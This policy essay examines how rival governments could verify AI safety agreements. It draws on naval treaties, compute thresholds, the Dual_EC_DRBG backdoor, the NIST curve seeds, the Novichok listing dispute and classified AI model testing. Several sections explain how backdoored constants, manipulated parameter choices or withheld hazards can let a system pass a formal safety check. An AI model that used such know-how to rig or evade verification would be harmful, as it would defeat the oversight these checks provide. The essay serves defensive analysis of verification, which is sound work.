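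Sometimes a government accepts a worse rule in exchange for something else. Japan came to Washington wanting 70 percent of the American battleship tonnage and settled for 60. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in most of the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less dangerous to Japan. Japan also kept the Mutsu, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for. And the ratio was better than Japan could expect without a treaty. According to Naval Gazing, Japan's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's, so it would have lost an unrestricted building race.

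### A draft treaty with a compute threshold

Proposals for AI often use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP, as a stand-in for how dangerous the resulting system might be. Like tonnage, this count is a single number that applies to everyone and that inspectors can estimate from the hardware.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the case for it, and If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a version of the text. These are its main limits:

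- No country may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need international approval.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues say they chose low thresholds because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They also admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

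The thresholds would apply to new training and leave existing models in use. China's DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, are both above the limit. People could still run them, but no one could train a successor on the same scale. The same is true of much larger American models. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months in 2025. Under their thresholds, the United States could not extend that lead and China could not train a larger model to catch up, so the treaty would preserve the lead more than give it up. The Washington treaty, which the draft cites as a precedent, likewise let countries keep listed ships that they could not freely replace.

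Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including rivals, make the freeze more unequal. Chinese developers have published many of their best models, while the leading American companies have kept most of theirs closed. When the treaty took effect, Americans could therefore use both countries' open models and their own closed ones, but the Chinese would not have the weights of the closed American models.

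The limit on further training favours China in one respect, because it allows more additional training for small, efficient models. Chinese companies have had good reason to build such models because American export controls restrict their supply of chips. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, so 10²³ FLOP is enough to train it on about 450 billion more tokens. A model with ten times as many active parameters could be trained on only about 45 billion more.

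Monitoring would fall more heavily on the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. But the draft's definition of a cluster treats both countries' technology alike, and its examples include both Nvidia and Huawei machines.

The training limits have no exemption for armed forces. The draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medicine as possible exceptions, which would need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. But an army can use an existing model to analyse satellite images without training anything, so the side with the better models could keep that military advantage too.

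### An American rule and a Chinese plan

The American government used a threshold 100 times higher. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of AI chips and models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and exempted open-weight models. Its stated aim was to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping the most advanced technology from rivals.

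DeepSeek-R1 was about 25 times below this threshold and was exempt anyway because its weights were open. The restriction on models therefore fell first on American companies, the only ones likely to have closed models that large to export. It did not limit what they or the American armed forces did with such models at home. The rule's chip controls were openly unequal. They gave close allies nearly free access, capped sales to most other countries and shut out China and Russia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the whole framework.

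If the United States and a rival government agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would at first bind the United States more, because American companies have more chips and train larger models. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would bind developers in both countries but preserve any existing gap between them. The government that is ahead may therefore prefer the lower limit, and the one that is behind the higher one, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

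China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, has no compute threshold. It calls for cooperation on open-source AI, wider access to computing infrastructure, a graded approach to risk, and a central role for the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to keep AI from being limited to a few countries and companies.

Poorer countries could benefit from the plan, but it would also suit China. Wider access to computing power would require more of the United States, which restricts chip exports, than of China, which wants to buy the chips. Support for open-source AI would change little for Chinese companies that already publish their models, but it would put pressure on American companies whose business depends on keeping theirs closed. The plan concentrates on civilian development and sets no limits on military systems.

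The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closer to a specification because it grades risk by factors that include how widely a system is used and where. A popular chatbot from either country would score high on breadth of use, while a military system with a few hundred users would score low. The factor for where a system is used could correct this, but two governments would have to negotiate how much weight to give each factor.

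Before signing a specification, rival governments should apply each definition to a list of the systems both sides already have, as the negotiators in Washington did with their battleships. Each government could then see whom the wording binds and ask for something in return. But the result would soon be out of date. A ton was the same in 1936 as in 1922, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the time of signing. Their draft restricts research for this reason. Otherwise, a threshold that was fair at first would come to favour the side with the better algorithms, even if both sides obeyed it.

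## Dual_EC_DRBG: a jointly adopted standard with a suspected backdoor

Negotiators can usually tell whom a definition favours by reading it, but they can learn much less from a bare number. In 2005 and 2006, international and American standards bodies adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. It relied on constants from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which never revealed how it had chosen them. The NSA protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it had reasons to want both strong and weak standards. Most cryptographers now believe that the constants gave the agency a secret way to predict the generator's output.

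### How two points could hide a backdoor

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers need numbers that no eavesdropper can guess. Each computer collects a little true randomness from its hardware, and a generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps an internal state, a secret number it updates at every step. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the later output, including the encryption keys. Computers send some of the output openly at the start of a connection, so a good generator must make it impossible to work back from the output to the state.

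Dual EC does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding $s$ copies of a point $P$ gives $sP$. This is quick to compute, but nobody has published a practical way to recover $s$ from $P$ and $sP$ when the numbers are large. The standard fixes two points, $P$ and $Q$. If the state is $s$, the generator outputs most of the bits of the first coordinate of $sQ$, and the first coordinate of $sP$ becomes the next state.

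Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain the weakness. Suppose somebody knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. They see some output, try at most 65,536 values for the part that the generator leaves out, and so recover $sQ$. Then they multiply by $d$:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

This gives them the next state and everything after it. Anyone can create such a pair of points by picking $d$ and $Q$ first and calculating $P$ from them.

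A suitable $d$ exists for every pair of points the standard could have used. The backdoor therefore depends on whether anyone knows $d$, which no test of the points can reveal. Users could still be exposed even if a tester confirmed that the points lie on the curve, that the software follows the standard and that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. A formal proof of security would have to assume that nobody knows $d$, which a proof checker can't verify.

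### How Dual EC became a standard

By 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had nearly finished its own standard for generating random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same two points. ISO accepted this and adopted Dual EC in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in June 2006.

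People involved had asked about the constants before either body adopted them. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, where $Q$ came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret number needed to use the backdoor. Johnson added that $Q$ could have come from a public procedure instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and forbidden him to discuss it publicly.

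In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible backdoor to the American committee drafting a related standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing equipment already used them. The American formula for Soviet nuclear tests also had classified constants, but nobody had asked the Soviets to adopt it. NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but it advised them not to and refused to certify products that used them.

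In 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands found another fault in Dual EC. Its output was slightly biased, so it failed a basic requirement that anyone could check. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of the output, which would also have closed the backdoor. The NSA said no fix was needed, and NIST accepted that.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the backdoor public at a conference in August 2007. When critics objected, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, and a widely sold library from RSA Security used it by default, although most cryptographers assumed that no one used it, partly because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

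In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported, based on NSA documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had a programme to weaken commercial encryption. The Times linked the programme to the 2006 standard. Within days, NIST told people to stop using Dual EC. It dropped the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

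### What is documented and what is inferred

*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) states that the NSA provided Dual EC. Johnson's email shows that the agency blocked a safer way to choose $Q$, and a leaked document describes a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". The mathematics is also undisputed. In 2014, Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, tested it by replacing the points in four software libraries with points whose $d$ they knew. Breaking a connection took them about two seconds with one version of RSA's library and about three hours in the harder of two cases with Microsoft's.

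The claim that the NSA kept $d$ is an inference, since no published document contains the number or shows the agency using it. The Times wrote only that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default, which shows that the agency wanted people to use it but doesn't establish why.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and was happy for others to substitute their own points. His account is hard to believe because it doesn't explain why the agency silenced Johnson or paid RSA, and because NIST's certification rule discouraged users from substituting their own points.

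A later case showed that the NSA was not the only danger. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC with a $Q$ that Juniper had chosen itself. They were supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway found that a programming error skipped this step, and that somebody had replaced Juniper's $Q$ in 2012. Anyone who knew the $d$ matching the new $Q$ could have decrypted private traffic for about three years.

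Anyone can confirm that the constant was changed by comparing old versions of the software. It is less certain who changed it, though Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the intrusion to Chinese state hackers. If that is right, a rival government exploited a weakness that American officials had probably designed for their own use.

### What the outside reviewers found

NIST asked a panel of outside experts to examine its work. In the review NIST (2014) published, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten judges it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. He finds that NIST acted in good faith but "failed to exercise independent judgment". NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff at the time. In a note on an early draft, Kelsey had written "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

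American law also required NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could take a disagreement over a standard as high as the President, and NIST could not act until the disagreement was resolved. Felten thought officials might have read this as an NSA veto. The agreement was still in force when NIST adopted Dual EC, and a 2010 revision removed the provision.

One NIST staff member told the panel that the institute had been wrong to ask whether it believed Dual EC contained a backdoor, and should have asked whether any algorithm that could contain one belonged in a standard. NIST could have answered the second question from the mathematics alone, without having to judge the NSA's honesty as the first required.

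The way committees work made matters worse. Felten observed that they often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one determined supporter, and Kelsey confirmed that Dual EC had such a supporter. The reviewers recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) responded that it had changed its processes, for instance by naming the NSA whenever it was a co-author. Kelsey doubted that new procedures alone would prevent another Dual EC and put more hope in a change of culture and more expertise.

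### The dispute over Simon and Speck

The NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in the summer of 2013, shortly before newspapers reported on Dual EC. A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable data into unreadable data. Simon and Speck were meant for small devices with little computing power. In 2014 the American delegation proposed them for an ISO standard.

The NSA said it had designed the ciphers for American government needs and had certified the strongest versions for national security systems. It also attested that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them. Its supporters could add that outside cryptographers had spent years attacking the ciphers without breaking the full versions.

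Opponents objected to the lack of explanation. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, from the Berlin business school ESMT, notes that the NSA published the ciphers without a security analysis or design criteria, which cryptographers normally consider mandatory. Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, write that the agency had "constantly and systematically" refused to explain its choices. After strong opposition, it released a design rationale in 2017, but Ashur and Luykx thought many questions remained open. Reuters reported that the doubters included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all American allies.

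Neither side had a decisive argument. The NSA's own use of Simon and Speck was weak evidence that they were safe, since a backdoor that only the NSA could open would not endanger American systems. The Defense Department had used Dual EC too. But Simon and Speck have a simple structure and contain nothing like Dual EC's two unexplained points, and nobody showed how the agency could have hidden a backdoor in them.

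ISO rejected Simon and Speck for its general standard in April 2018, after three and a half years. Seven months later, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, it published standards for using them in radio tags, the chips that shops and warehouses use to track goods. A different ISO committee handled those standards, and Genorma, a catalogue of standards, lists the one for Simon as confirmed in 2024. The ciphers may well be sound, but after Dual EC the NSA no longer had the benefit of the doubt. It had to prove its good faith, which is much harder than proving that a cipher resists known attacks.

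### The seeds of the NIST curves

Cryptographers had similar doubts about an older set of NSA constants, but those doubts turned out to be largely unfounded. In 2000 NIST published the elliptic curves that now protect much of the web. The NSA had supplied a number called a seed for each curve. A hash function scrambles the seed to produce part of the curve's equation, and anyone can repeat this step. Because the scrambling can't be reversed, a designer can't pick a curve first and then find a seed to match.

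Deriving a curve from a seed doesn't prevent a designer from trying many seeds. Felten gave the example of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million. In that case, the NSA could have generated about a million seeds, kept one that produced a weak curve and given that seed to NIST.

Nobody could say where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* records that when NIST was asked for its source material in 2019, it replied that it had no such documents. People searched for the joke for years, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding it.

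Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October 2026 that an internal version of the company's model had solved the puzzle and that there was no joke. The seeds came from drand48, a standard Unix random number generator, which somebody had started from the clock. Valsorda rewrote the procedure in another programming language and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). A program that starts drand48 at 01:52:34 (UTC) on 16 August 1997 and tests 20 bytes at a time reaches the seed of P-256, the most popular curve, on its 1,842nd attempt.

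The discovery greatly limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the curves. If the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it, it had about a billion options, or $2^{30}$. An attack that two cryptographers described in 2017 would have needed about $2^{70}$, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out that attack and that the NSA had too few options to target any small class of weak curves.

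He is right about small classes. If one curve in a million were weak, however, a billion options would still include about a thousand weak ones. Researchers would probably have found a weakness that common in 25 years of looking, though Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in unnamed cryptographic algorithms. It is also unclear why the NSA published only ten seeds when the procedure produces 21 suitable ones up to the last published ones. Valsorda suspects a bug or an extra test that used up some of the random numbers.

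The solution was possible only because the NSA had used a predictable generator. If Solinas had rolled dice and kept no record, the seeds would have been just as good, but nobody could have shown that they were.

### Safeguards for a world model with thousands of parameters

Cryptographers have several ways to rule out rigged constants, but most of these work less well for an AI world model, which might contain thousands of numbers fitted to data.

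The simplest safeguard is to derive constants by a public procedure. Felten suggested a public "ceremony" to choose $P$ and $Q$ at random, and the designers of another set of curves took their seeds from the digits of π and e. This still leaves some room for manipulation. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) points out that how hard sabotage is depends on which justifications the public will accept. If either π or e is acceptable, and so are several hash functions, a designer can try every combination and look for a weak result.

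A world model leaves much more room for manipulation. Parameters such as a toxin's lethal dose must be estimated from data rather than taken from the digits of π, so the governments would have to publish their data and a fixed procedure for fitting the parameters. Every fit involves debatable choices, such as which outliers to drop. Thirty yes-or-no choices allow about a billion different models, as many options as the NSA had with its clock. A government could try many of them and defend the one that suited its own AI system. The safeguard would therefore help only if the governments agreed on the procedure before either had seen the data.

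Two governments could also generate the constants jointly. For each constant, they would each choose a random number and exchange hashes of the numbers, so that neither could change its number later, then reveal the numbers and derive the constant from both. The result would be unpredictable even if only one government was honest. Averaging two estimates doesn't give the same protection against dishonesty. If one government reports a lethal dose correctly and the other reports ten times as much, the average is 5.5 times the true dose. Joint random numbers would still be useful for choosing which DNA orders to test a screening system on, because neither side could prepare its model for them.

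In the late 1990s, NIST held an open competition to replace its old encryption standard. Cryptographers from around the world attacked each other's designs, and a Belgian design won. Rival governments could hold a similar contest between world models, scored on cases the modelers had not seen. Each side would have a strong incentive to find the other's mistakes. But the model with the best average score could still be wrong about a critical toxin. The contestants would also need to see the data, some of which might be too dangerous to share.

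Independent re-derivation settled the question of the curve seeds because Valsorda's program produced exactly the same numbers. Repeating a large machine-learning run rarely gives exactly the same results, so the governments would have to accept small differences. If they allowed differences of 1 percent and the proof's bound were the product of 100 parameters, a government could lower every parameter by 1 percent and reduce the bound to about 37 percent of its true value. A system at two and a half times the limit would then pass. Re-deriving the parameters from the same data would also reproduce any error in that data.

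Felten's preferred remedy for Dual EC would probably carry over best. He would have added a final scrambling step to the generator so that knowing $d$ gave no advantage and the origin of the points no longer mattered. Similarly, two governments could use the credal sets described earlier to require that a proof hold for every parameter value in an agreed range. A wider range would raise the bound, so it would help to identify the few dozen parameters that affect the bound most and focus negotiations on those.

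For an AI safety proof, each government should ask whether its rival could have hidden something in a parameter before asking whether it did. It can investigate the first question by studying the model itself. But it could not always remove the suspect part, as NIST eventually did. NIST's standard contained three other generators, so users lost very little when it removed Dual EC. A government that rejected every parameter its rival could have tampered with might have no world model left.

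## Secret knowledge of chemical, biological and cyber hazards

A government may not know about a hazard that a rival has left out of a shared model, so it can't dispute the omission the way cryptographers could dispute the visible constants in Dual EC. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar gap. For more than 20 years, its lists of dangerous chemicals omitted the Soviet Union's Novichok nerve agents, although several of the treaty's members knew about them.

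### Who knew about Novichok

Western governments reportedly got most of their knowledge of the nerve agent Novichok from one Russian scientist, a secret informant for German intelligence. According to *German intelligence got Novichok sample in 1990s* (Pearson, 2018), which summarises an investigation by German newspapers and broadcasters, he offered a sample in the early 1990s in return for asylum. Some German officials worried that accepting it would make it look as if Germany wanted chemical weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl eventually let a Swedish laboratory analyse the sample, and it gave Germany the formula. Kohl ordered his intelligence service to tell Germany's closest allies, including the United States and Britain. Some countries then made small amounts to develop countermeasures.

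*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew of the Soviet Novichok programme by the 1990s but did not raise the agents in the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations. They feared exposing their sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new kind of weapon. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 without Novichok agents on Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls.

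Russia also kept quiet about its Novichok programme, and arrested Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had revealed it, for divulging state secrets. The NZ Herald reports that he could not learn the details of the charge because they were themselves a state secret. President Yeltsin's government said it was not stockpiling Novichok and so felt no duty to report it. "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules," said General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament. Russia now denies that it ever researched or produced the agents.

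In 2008 Mirzayanov, by then in the United States, published formulas in a book. A few months later, the US State Department wrote instructions for American delegates to a meeting of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. The leaked cable, *Australia Group* (2009), told them that if anyone mentioned the book, they should "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" and suggest leaving it to "experts in capitals".

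The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its scientific board reviews new developments for the member states. In 2013 the board's chair reported that it had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of Novichok (OPCW, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, 2013). Some member states had already had this information for about 20 years.

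Governments kept the formulas for Novichok nerve agents secret even though anyone could buy a book containing published versions. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that the published formulas contradicted one another and that nobody could verify them from open sources. An official list would have revealed which ones were real. Governments also worried that they would have to regulate the ingredients, which could hamper the chemical industry, according to Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*.

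But the secrecy also caused problems. In 2013 the scientific board warned that inspectors might fail to detect unlisted chemicals if the OPCW's reference database contained only listed ones. Independent scientists also had little information for studying treatments.

### Salisbury and the two proposals

In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

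Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW gave a classified report to its Executive Council, on which Russia sat, and a summary to the public, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018).

In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia replied in November with five groups of its own:

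| Russian group | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Small parts of the two Western families | Adopted within those families |
| 3 | One more Novichok agent | Adopted |
| 4 | A different type of agent, which the United States had studied in the Cold War but never made into weapons | Adopted |
| 5 | Chemicals that some publications had linked to Novichok | Dropped |

Each side therefore proposed listing something from the other's past. Russia also proposed banning several agents that it said it had never made.

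The Executive Council approved the Western proposal in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council rejected the Russian proposal because members could not agree on its fifth group, which the OPCW's staff thought did not meet the criteria for the list. The treaty gives members 90 days to object to such decisions. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the full conference of member states. Russia offered to merge them, but the Western sponsors refused, and in September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal.

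On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the Western text in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and the Russian one in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The chair passed both with one stroke of the gavel. They took effect in June 2020 and were the first changes to the lists since the treaty came into force in 1997.

Kelle points out that the word Novichok does not appear in the amended lists or in the OPCW's documents on how to apply them. Leaving it out probably made it easier for governments to agree that the chemicals belonged on a list, even though they bitterly disagreed about who had made them and who had used them.

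The amendment came too late to reveal much about the old programme. Members don't have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had developed Novichok. The lists were also soon out of date. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on them.

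### Naming a hazard or leaving it out

Suppose Governments A and B want proof that an AI system for designing medicines will not design a chemical weapon. Their specification lists the forbidden chemicals, but A knows of another chemical weapon that isn't on the list. If A adds it, everyone who reads the specification learns about it. If A leaves it out, the verifier may issue a valid certificate for a system that would design the chemical for anyone who asked.

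Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year (0.0001), and the proof gives a bound of 0.00005 for the listed chemicals. If the secret chemical adds 0.0003, the true risk is 0.00035, three and a half times the limit, and only A knows this.

A could reject the system. But if the system has passed the agreed test, B will realise from the rejection that something is missing from the list, and its chemists can start looking for it. B also can't tell a real secret from an excuse, so a government that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry could claim to have secret reasons every time.

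A can't safely stay silent either. It can add a private filter to its own systems, but B's systems could still design the weapon, perhaps for a terrorist who uses it against A.

Whether to keep a hazard secret depends largely on who already knows about it. In 1993, most countries would have learned from a public list about weapons they had never heard of. After 2008 they would have learned less from it, and doctors and inspectors could have used the information. The Western governments had a good case for secrecy at first, but they probably kept it up for too long.

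### A ban based on purpose

The treaty covers unlisted agents through its general purpose criterion, which makes any toxic chemical a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Salisbury attack was therefore illegal even though the agent was not on a list. In 2013 the scientific board recommended no change to the lists, stressing that this definition already covered every chemical that could serve as a weapon.

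However, the OPCW's routine declarations and inspections follow the lists. Governments can apply the criterion after an attack, but inspectors need to know beforehand what to look for.

A formal specification could contain a similar clause. It might require that, for every toxic chemical and every quantity larger than permitted uses need, the probability that the system helps someone obtain it stays below the limit. Mathematicians write statements about "every" member of an infinite set all the time. The hard part is defining the other terms:

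- **Quantity** is the easiest. The treaty already sets an annual amount below which research laboratories need not declare their work.
- **Purpose** is harder, because the world model would have to infer a user's intentions from requests that may be lies.
- **Toxicity** is the hardest. The model would need a rule that classifies every possible molecule, including those that nobody has tested.

Governments encountered the toxicity problem with DNA orders years ago. A leaked cable, US Embassy Paris' *BW/CW Allied Consultations, Paris, March 4-5, Wrap-Up* (2009), describes a meeting at which American, British, French and German officials discussed screening such orders. The Americans asked who would set up a database of harmful sequences, who would pay for it and who would make sure it was accurate. The American representative, Robert Mikulak, was interested in moving away from lists, but said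 the science could not yet predict danger directly from a sequence.

AI has made such predictions much better since then. But a predictor trained on public data is likely to be least reliable for undisclosed agents, because the best data on them are also secret. A purpose clause would still improve on a list alone, because a chemical missing from a list is treated as safe, whereas the governments can include a predictor's error rate in the bound.

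### Classified tests of AI models

Governments already use secret knowledge to test AI systems, though so far only for themselves and their allies. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum that divided this work among American agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA was to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department and other agencies were to work on chemical and biological risks. A centre within NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, coordinates testing with AI companies.

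The nuclear work is the best documented. A company can't easily write its own test for nuclear secrets, because American law restricts who may know them. Anthropic therefore let the NNSA test its Claude models, and in August 2025 the two announced a classifier they had developed together to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that allowed the company's technical staff to see it. Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations, so the two tested the classifier on about 300 artificial prompts. It caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. That is a good result, but real weapon-makers may write differently from the people who wrote the test.

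Outsiders learn very little from the government's own tests. In its 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that it does not publish the results and that it receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the NNSA.

Britain's AI Security Institute works with the country's intelligence and defence agencies. It keeps its methods confidential, partly so that developers can't prepare their models for the tests, and withholds results that affect national security. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour code names, so readers could not tell which company had made which model. Several answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training.

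These arrangements work reasonably well when the company, the testers and the public share a government they can hold to account. A rival government would learn only that American or British officials were satisfied. It could not use their tests in its own proof, and it would not know whether those officials had applied the same standard to its systems.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

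On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

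The government's warnings had been confusing. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

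Suppose A and B had agreed earlier in the year on a world model for cyberattacks that assumed nobody could break a certain encryption algorithm in a reasonable time. A verifier might have proved, relative to that model, that an AI system could not read the other side's encrypted messages. If A's companies then found a weakness in the algorithm, the proof would still pass every check, but A would know one of its premises was false. B would have no reason to reopen the model. Even after an announcement like the one in December, B would not know which assumption had failed, and without the dates it couldn't tell how long the model had been wrong or which certificates to distrust.

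The companies had good reasons to withhold the details, since publishing an attack before people have replaced the algorithm would help criminals and spies. But the secrecy may not last long. If the two companies found the same weaknesses, a Chinese laboratory could too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A and B might then each know that the shared model was wrong and assume that the other did not know.

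### Prohibitions that are broad on purpose

The December statement shows one way to warn people without naming a hazard. The companies urged everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, so a cautious government can stop trusting all the older algorithms those standards replace. A world model could likewise assume that an attacker can break any of them. The resulting bound would be higher than necessary, but it would cover the secret weakness.

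However, B would have to trust the advice, which comes partly from the NSA, the suspected author of the backdoor in Dual EC. B might prefer to choose its own replacement.

Broad entries can also hide a dangerous chemical among harmless ones. Kelle counts about 300 billion possible combinations within a family under the wording of the Western proposal. A reader learns that some of these chemicals are dangerous, but not which ones. The Russian entry for a single agent reveals that agent and leaves its close relatives off the list. Costanzi and Koblentz recommend extending the entry to the whole family.

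A broad ban does little harm if people don't need what it forbids. The OPCW's scientific board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents, so governments could ban billions of them with little disruption. Even that ban may not be broad enough, as the attack on Navalny showed. Broad bans are harder in biology, because researchers need sequences that closely resemble those of dangerous pathogens to make vaccines and diagnostic tests. A DNA-screening system that rejected everything similar to a pathogen would be safe, but laboratories would stop using it.

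### Reviewers with access to secrets

Two governments could instead share their secret knowledge of hazards with a small group of reviewers from both countries or from neutral ones. The reviewers would test each AI system against these hazards and report only whether it passed. The Salisbury case provides some support for this. Several laboratories independently analysed the samples and identified the same chemical, without the OPCW having to publish its formula. Their work did not settle who had carried out the attack, which they had not been asked to determine.

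Reviewers can only assess what governments give them. The OPCW's scientific board included experts from many countries, but in 2013 it lacked information about Novichok because the governments with that information had not shared it. A might also refuse to show its worst secrets to reviewers who could pass them to B. Neutral reviewers would reduce that worry, but they would be obvious targets for any intelligence service that wanted the list.

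### Sealed components and the Trilateral Initiative

A machine might be easier to trust than a person. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explored this idea in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. The two countries had plutonium left over from dismantled weapons, and they considered letting the IAEA verify that it did not go back into new ones. But detailed measurements could reveal how the weapons worked, so neither country would let inspectors see the measurements.

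Their scientists designed an information barrier. Instruments measure the radiation from a closed container, and a computer in a sealed cabinet compares the results with agreed thresholds. The inspectors see only green or red lights, one each for whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount.

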